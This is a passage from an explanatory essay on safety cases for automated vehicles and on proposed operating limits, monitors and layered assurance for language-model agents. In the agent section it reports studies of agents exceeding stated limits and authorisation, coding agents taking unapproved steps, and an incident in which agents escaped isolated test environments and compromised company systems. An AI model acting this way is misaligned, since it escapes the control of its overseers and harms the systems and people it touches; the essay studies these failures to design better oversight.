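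The claim can be false even if all the evidence in the table is correct, because the engineers considered one vehicle at a time. A cloudburst reaches every shuttle on the route at once, but the nearest parking place has room for only two. If three head there, the third stops in the road. SACE does not explicitly deal with several systems working together, so a team that followed it closely could miss this problem.

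The engineers could add more parking places, or assign each shuttle a different one before it sets out. Until they do, they should limit both the claim and the service to routes with no more than two shuttles.

### Keeping the case up to date

Software updates and experience on the road can undermine a safety case that was sound at approval. SACE covers only work done before release. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to maintain the argument after release. The main purpose of their method is to show people which parts of the written argument they need to repair, unlike methods that calculate confidence while an aircraft taxis.

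Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. If the dose rate exceeds a first threshold, the robot slows down. Above a second threshold, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both cases it ignores its operator's commands, so nobody can override the protection. It also ends the mission if its battery runs low.

Claims in the robot's safety case have labels that software can read. A label can identify the assumption behind a claim, the monitor that checks it, the minimum acceptable confidence (such as 0.95) or the cost of replacing the evidence. The software marks a claim as reopened if a monitor finds that an assumption no longer holds or if confidence falls below the minimum.

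Suppose one claim is that the robot slows down promptly in strong radiation, assuming its sensor sends a reading every second. During a patrol, the sensor sends nothing for ten seconds. At half a metre per second, the robot travels five metres without a reading. The monitor logs the gap, which reopens the claim.

Engineers then collect the logs and trace which other claims rest on the same assumption. They sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide how to replace the missing evidence based on its cost and how critical each claim is. For some claims they can rerun an automated check with the longer gap. Others need a new simulation or a manual review. If the new evidence supports a claim, perhaps at a lower speed, they close the claim and adjust the monitor.

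Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the stage before release. They checked a model of the robot with two verification tools, one for its logic and one for its probabilities. Their software rewrites the matching part of the argument when the probability tool's results change, but people must still link the logic tool's results by hand. The stages for operation and later updates exist only as a design, so nobody knows how many claims would be reopened in a week of a robot's operation. If harmless sensor gaps reopened dozens of claims, engineers might start closing those claims without much thought.

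The automatic rewriting keeps the argument consistent with the model, but the model may be wrong about the robot or its surroundings. Even if every check succeeded, the example robot's halting in strong radiation would deserve a doubt in the safety case, because stopping there exposes its electronics to more radiation, and whoever retrieves the robot must deal with that radiation too.

The hardest decision for a fleet of cars is what the cars may do while a claim in the safety case is open. If reopening a claim about construction zones automatically barred the cars from routes through those zones, the public would be protected without waiting for a recall. A company might then be reluctant to let its monitors reopen claims, so an authority would need to check the monitors' settings.

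### Fixed tests and driving examiners

The main alternative to a safety case is a fixed test with a measurable result. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) finds both approaches in the older UN rule on automated lane keeping. The rule's required distance to the vehicle ahead is specific enough to measure in many scenarios. For example, if a rule required a gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, an inspector would measure whether the car stayed at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Other requirements are general and have no metric, so the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and argue that the response is good enough.

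A fixed test gives every manufacturer the same target, and an outsider can repeat it. It is also easy to enforce, because a car that keeps only 20 metres away fails regardless of its manufacturer's arguments. But a car can pass every test and still fail in a condition the tests omit, and developers may tune it to the published scenarios. After a decade of work, the UN forum chose a structured argument over what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a "single, bright-line performance metric".

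The United States began a project in July 2026 to write performance standards, aiming for measurable tests that a vehicle passes or fails. This suits American law, which requires regulators to state vehicle safety standards in objective terms and has manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval. A standard that required a convincing argument for safety would be hard to enforce there, since no official reads the argument before the vehicle goes on sale.

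The United States has not rejected safety cases, however. It voted for the global regulation, and on 31 July NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are open until the end of July 2027. The country will probably require tests for what engineers can measure and leave safety arguments voluntary for everything else, including most unexpected conditions.

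Britain plans to apply the UN Regulation and then add its own check. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The June 2026 draft contains ten principles. Among other things, they require vehicles to obey traffic law, adapt to road and weather conditions, and interact safely with emergency services. Under the ninth, a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits it was designed for, recognise those limits, and have a strategy for when it risks exceeding them. Under the sixth, manufacturers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which addresses the problem Koopman and Widen raise.

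The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against one. British fleets will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Above all, a collision rate becomes known only after the cars have been driving, which is too late to inform the decision to let them start. These are good reasons against a target at approval, but weaker ones against a target for the annual review of the whole fleet, which the Act also requires.

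The draft instead describes behaviour that assessors can observe. Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt driving examiners' framework, at first for assessing pilot schemes. In public workshops, people also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics.

The weakness of this approach is that an examiner sees only ordinary driving. A test of a human driver can be short because people who handle a junction well usually also understand a flooded road or an injured person under the car. Software that handles the junction perfectly may lack that understanding. The ninth principle therefore needs different evidence from the others, closer to the shuttle's safety case than to a test drive.

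The draft leaves cyber resilience to other parts of the regulatory system. This keeps the principles short, but an assessor who sees a vehicle detect its limits also needs to know whether someone could forge the signal it relies on. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026.

### When authors look for support for their own claim

A company writes a safety case to get permission to sell a product. Its engineers may look for evidence that supports each claim and stop when they have enough, without meaning to deceive anyone. The format encourages this because it starts from the conclusion.

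Selection can make a false claim look well supported. Suppose a claim is false, but any single study has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to support it. If a company runs 20 independent studies, the chance of at least one favourable result is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

An assessor who sees only that result will probably be misled, because it is weak evidence when seen alongside the 19 others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a partial remedy, in which the manufacturer provides the complete set of tests for each requirement, including the failures.

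In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe, and treated the case as paperwork.

Supporters of safety cases reply that someone other than the author has to assess them. Under the UN Regulation, the authority that grants approval does this. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, which failed to challenge the work properly. Mutual recognition adds to the risk, because approval from one lenient authority can give a system access to many markets. In January, Switzerland asked whether the clause on approval authorities' competencies also covers authorities that receive an approval from abroad.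 The United Kingdom answered that it covers only the granting authority. Countries that accept foreign approvals therefore have good reason to ask how the granting authority reached its decision.

A second reply is to make authors record their doubts. For every important claim, they write down what would prove it false, what they did to find out, and what remains unresolved. This counters the habit of looking only for supporting evidence and gives an assessor a place to start. It helps only if the doubts reach the people who decide. The company that prepared the Nimrod safety case had left many hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to its customer.

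Reporting duties are probably the best answer, because the manufacturer does not choose what happens on the road. If the shuttle's safety case allows for rain that intensifies by 2 mm/h per minute and a storm exceeds that, the authority can see from the report that an assumption was wrong. Reports come too late to help anyone hurt in the first accident, and they can be incomplete, as when Cruise omitted the dragging. The UN's requirement for a data recorder makes such an omission easier to discover.

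An authority can also choose some of the tests itself. Suppose a vehicle fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and the manufacturer presents only successes. If the authority picks 20 scenarios at random, it has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, so the manufacturer takes a substantial risk by hiding a common weakness. If the vehicle fails only one of the 1,000 scenarios, the chance falls to 2 per cent, and the authority still depends on the manufacturer's argument.

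## Proposals to set operating limits for language-model agents

A carmaker can describe the roads, weather and traffic that its safety case covers, known as the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Operating conditions are harder to describe for a language-model agent, which is a program or robot that uses a language model to plan and act on instructions in ordinary words. People can ask it for almost anything, and its surroundings include web pages, messages and other software. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed an equivalent of the ODD for these agents. Their proposals are mostly untested and depend on turning written limits into conditions that software can check.

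### Open-ended requests and surroundings made of text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so a web page in its surroundings can also be a source of instructions. Rain, by contrast, can obscure a car's camera but can't give the car a new destination. A language-model agent's range of actions is also open-ended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents combine tools as they work and visit addresses that nobody listed in advance.

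*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment, defines an agent's domain by its use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. It lists 52 use cases in finance, and Hsu and colleagues expect the list to grow. An agent has to recognise a request from outside its domain and then halt, refuse or pass it to a person. The claim that an agent is reliable can lapse when the bank changes the agent's model or tools. For example, adding a payment tool lets an agent move money when it could previously only read accounts.

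Tests suggest that language models do not reliably keep to such limits on their own. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models a narrow job, such as scheduling medical appointments, and then asked them exam questions on other subjects. Three large models failed to refuse 12 per cent of these questions on average, with individual rates ranging from under 1 per cent to 30 per cent.

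Newer models also exceed their limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks with limits stated in plain words. The models kept to the limits in 34 to 87 per cent of trials. No task could be completed within the limits, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer violations. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents built on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 completed about three quarters of a sample of tasks without exceeding their authorisation. The rest include tasks that they simply failed to finish.

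Users often don't state the limits on what an agent may do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that finish a harmless programming task but also take steps the user never approved. A test for this behavior would be easier if its instructions stated the limits, because the agent would no longer have to infer them.

These results favour enforcing limits outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues for this and discusses an incident at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off, agents escaped their isolated test environments and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

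### The three-layer architecture

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues proposed surrounding the model with three separately certified layers. Each layer has a contract under which it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

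| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee | What the monitor checks | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User Assurance Layer | An authorised person made the request | The plan uses only authorised places, handles "if" conditions correctly and breaks no policy or ethical rule | The request, the user's permissions, and whether the plan is feasible, permitted and faithful to the request | Ask for clarification or refuse |
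| Operational Assurance Layer | The plan meets the user layer's guarantee | The agent acts only inside its ODD, with less autonomy as conditions worsen | Sensor data, from which it estimates the state of the surroundings | Restrict the plan, hand over to a person or go to a minimal risk condition |
| Functional Assurance Layer | The agent is inside its ODD and within its speed limit | No collisions, no excessive force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation | The agent's movement, continuously | Override the command or stop |

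The operational design domain here covers access rules and privacy as well as physical conditions. A robot may be able to drive down a hospital corridor, for example, but not be allowed to at certain hours. The operational layer also sets which tools the agent may use and how long it may act before the next checkpoint.

Each layer can set numerical limits and forbidden zones, and the strictest limit applies. If the three layers allow speeds of up to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second, the robot may travel at up to 0.5 metres per second.

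### A care-home robot's round

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the design with a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The language model turns these instructions into a plan.

The User Assurance Layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that left out the water, sent the robot into a room during rest hours without the caregiver's permission, or took it through a bathroom with its cameras on.

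The Operational Assurance Layer then compares the surroundings with the operational design domain (ODD). Staff are performing a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the visit there is outside the ODD. The layer removes that visit from the plan and notifies the caregiver, while the rest of the round goes ahead. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the ODD if the robot drives slowly.

On the way, a resident steps into the corridor, and the Functional Assurance Layer makes the robot wait. In Room 12, it limits the force of the robot's arm as it hands over the water. In Room 18, someone has moved the furniture and blocked the delivery point. The functional layer reports this upwards with a new obstacle map, and the operational layer issues new limits. If the robot still can't finish safely, the user layer has the plan revised or informs the caregiver.

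Blocking one visit works because the robot can skip a room. If the whole robot left its domain, for example because the lights failed, it would have to enter a minimal risk condition, and a robot parked in a corridor could obstruct an evacuation. Skipping Room 15 also leaves a resident without a visit until the caregiver reads the notification. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture certifies safety but not usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action could be certified.

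### How the probabilities combine

Let $p_U$ be the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O\mid U}$ the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and $p_{F\mid OU}$ the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. If each is 0.99, then

$$\Pr(\text{all three hold}) = p_U \times p_{O\mid U} \times p_{F\mid OU} = 0.99^3 \approx 0.97.$$

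This is exact and doesn't require the layers to be independent. Each layer covers a different danger, so all three have to succeed, and multiplying their probabilities lowers the overall one. A robot doing 20 tasks a day would break at least one guarantee about four times a week, though not every breach would hurt someone. Reaching 0.999 overall would require each layer to fail only about once in 3,000 tasks.

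Suppose engineers know that each of three guarantees holds in 99 per cent of tasks, but not how the failures overlap. All three then hold together in between 97 per cent of tasks, if the failures always fall on different tasks, and 99 per cent, if they always fall on the same ones. Shared failures therefore raise the overall figure, but they are probably more dangerous, because no later check is working to catch a bad plan.

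In their own illustration, Bensalem and colleagues multiply 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 to get 0.857, which is below 0.97 and means that about one task in seven has a broken guarantee. They would put the factors at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, for a product of 0.787, if the later layers gained nothing from the filtering by earlier ones. They based the 0.90 partly on the 12 per cent error rate that Lei and colleagues reported for chat assistants answering exam questions, which is weak evidence about whether a robot recognises a closed room.

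### What it would take to know that a layer reaches 0.99

By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 tasks without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that a layer fails in less than 1 per cent of tasks. To show with the same confidence that this holds for all three layers together, each layer would need about 410 tasks without a failure. The functional layer would have to be tested on tasks in which the first two guarantees had held.

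These numbers are modest, but several things must be true for them to mean anything:

- The tasks have to be representative and independent, like Waymo's miles. Three hundred requests from two caregivers may differ very little. Each step of an agent's work also depends on the text before it, and the same instruction can produce different plans.
- Someone has to recognise every failure. If reviewers miss half of the plans that misread a request, 300 apparently clean tasks show only a failure rate below 2 per cent.
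- The model has to stay the same. Bensalem and colleagues say that engineers must estimate the probabilities afresh after replacing or updating it.

Statisticians have methods for dependent data, but Bensalem and colleagues know of none that handles dependence, different kinds of layers and shared failures together. They report no experiments and describe their formulas as targets for certification.

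### SecODD's limits for automated cyber defence

Kang and colleagues proposed the SecODD framework in October 2026 for agents that respond to cyberattacks. It avoids some of this difficulty because an organisation defines the domain by listing the systems an agent may touch, the times when it may act, the sensitivity of the data involved and the responses it may use. In their example, the agent may isolate a single computer but may not revoke login credentials across the whole organisation. Software can look up most of these limits without interpreting a sentence.

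The table shows what its four conditions for authorising an action require.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The action is inside the declared domain | A dated version of the domain and a list of forbidden actions |
| Interruptible | A qualified person can understand and override the action within a set time | Approval logs and tests of the override channels |
| Recoverable | Staff have rehearsed undoing the action, or have a documented fallback with minimum risk | Rehearsal records and recovery times |
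| Reconstructable from evidence | Logs that the agent cannot rewrite record its inputs, software versions and commands | The share of required records available after an incident |

An agent works in one of four states: advising only, taking reversible actions, taking high-impact actions with prior authorisation, or halted. If a rehearsal fails or recovery takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until staff repeat the test. This rule is stronger than requiring a recovery plan, because a plan can go out of date without anyone noticing.

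Kang and colleagues applied the framework to two hypothetical incidents. In the first, an agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and isolates an important server, disrupting a customer-facing service. The action passes on interruption, recovery and evidence but fails on bounds, because the organisation hadn't given the agent the transfer schedule. In the second, a clock drifts after maintenance, so valid one-time login codes stop working. The agent assumes an attack and locks out legitimate users across the organisation. This action fails on bounds and interruption, because the agent involved a person only after acting.

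The exercise shows how an auditor might apply the framework, but Kang and colleagues chose the facts and assigned the results themselves. They have not measured how the framework performs in a working security centre. The first incident also shows that a list, though easy to check, is only as good as the information people enter. Customers lost their service even though the action was reversible.

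### Stress tests and rules for handing over

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy: How Operations Research Powers and Orchestrates Generative AI Systems*, argued in December 2025 that agents need more structure as they gain autonomy. Operations research is the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. They want engineers to choose a decision rule $\theta$ by its result under the worst plausible conditions:

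$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[C(\theta, x)].$$

Here $C$ is the cost of using the rule in situation $x$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability distributions that might describe the future. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent can follow one of two rules. Rule A costs 10 on a normal day and 100 during a surge of patients, while rule B costs 14 and 30. If surges happen on 2 per cent of days, A has the lower average cost, at 11.8 against 14.3. If surges might happen on up to 10 per cent of days, A's worst average cost is 19 and B's is 15.6, so B does better on the stress test. The test protects only against conditions included in $\mathcal{P}$, so it would not cover a computer network failure that the hospital had never considered.

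The paper also proposes written rules for returning decisions to people. A first breach of a threshold would narrow what the agent may do. Repeated breaches would switch it to a conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state would require a person's approval before the agent commits to anything. The designers would specify what information the person receives, and set the thresholds by weighing missed problems against false alarms and staff workload. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this in use.

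A rule that requires approval doesn't ensure that reviewers consider each proposal before approving it. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose checking the logs and counting the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if reviewers accept everything within seconds and never edit or reject a proposal. An organisation can also insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. This would be a useful addition to any of the handover rules, including SecODD's.

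### Whether the layers are structurally required

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no design with fewer than three separately certified stages can be adequate, because the information needed for the checks becomes available at different times. A system must check permission before it acts, because it may be unable to undo a physical action. It can confirm that Room 15 is free only after it has sensor data, and it can detect whether the arm presses too hard only once the arm moves. A design that merges two of these checks must either run a check without the necessary information or run the checks separately inside one component, where outsiders can't audit them one by one.

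This is a convincing argument against relying on a single filter for the model's text. It is less convincing as a proof that exactly three layers are necessary, because any successful design with fewer layers would count as having three hidden ones. The functional layer is also defined by movement and force, which a program that books flights doesn't have. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) proposes a possible substitute that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against contracts.

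The separation is also less complete than the argument requires. Whether a visit disturbs a resident may depend on whether the resident is asleep, which the user layer cannot determine before the robot checks. The user layer can require the plan to include this check, but it can't certify in advance that the robot will follow the caregiver's wishes.

### Whether anyone can check limits written in words

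The main objection is that the first guarantee may be impossible to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a formal policy should allow and forbid exactly what the original wording does, in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that if the formal policy omits a condition, enforcement during operation can't restore it.

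Some limits are easy to translate into software checks. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with a rule about windows and air conditioning. When the assistant switches on the air conditioning, software reads the position of every window and applies the required action to any that is open beyond a set value. A limit such as "Do not disturb residents" is harder to translate because it has no set value to check against.

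In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written airline and retail policies into rules for a customer-service agent. Of the candidate rules, 37 per cent for the airline and 13 per cent for the retailer had structural defects. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which also blocked the tools for identifying customers. Conventional software found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools.

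In simulated customer service, the repaired rules reduced the share of the agent's record-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. The agent also completed airline tasks more consistently. However, Yu and colleagues counted violations against formal versions of the policies, so these figures can't show whether those versions capture what the policies' writers meant.

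Errors of meaning are harder to find than structural errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a check that translates formal rules back into words and compares the result with the original text. The check found 24 or 26 of 31 errors, depending on which model made the comparison. The errors it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, so a human reviewer might miss them too.

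The objection undermines Bensalem and colleagues' calculation but doesn't refute the case for layers, and they themselves list the translation of intent and policy as an open problem. If the later layers each reach 0.99 and the user layer's true figure could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, the total lies between 0.78 and 0.97, and better engineering in those later layers cannot narrow that range much.

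Designers can rely less on wording by replacing a vague limit with a narrower one that software can check. A care home could switch off a robot's cameras wherever the map shows a bathroom. It could also replace "do not disturb residents" with a ban on entering rooms between 13:00 and 14:30. The robot could still wake a resident who is asleep at 14:45, so staff need to know which rule it follows.
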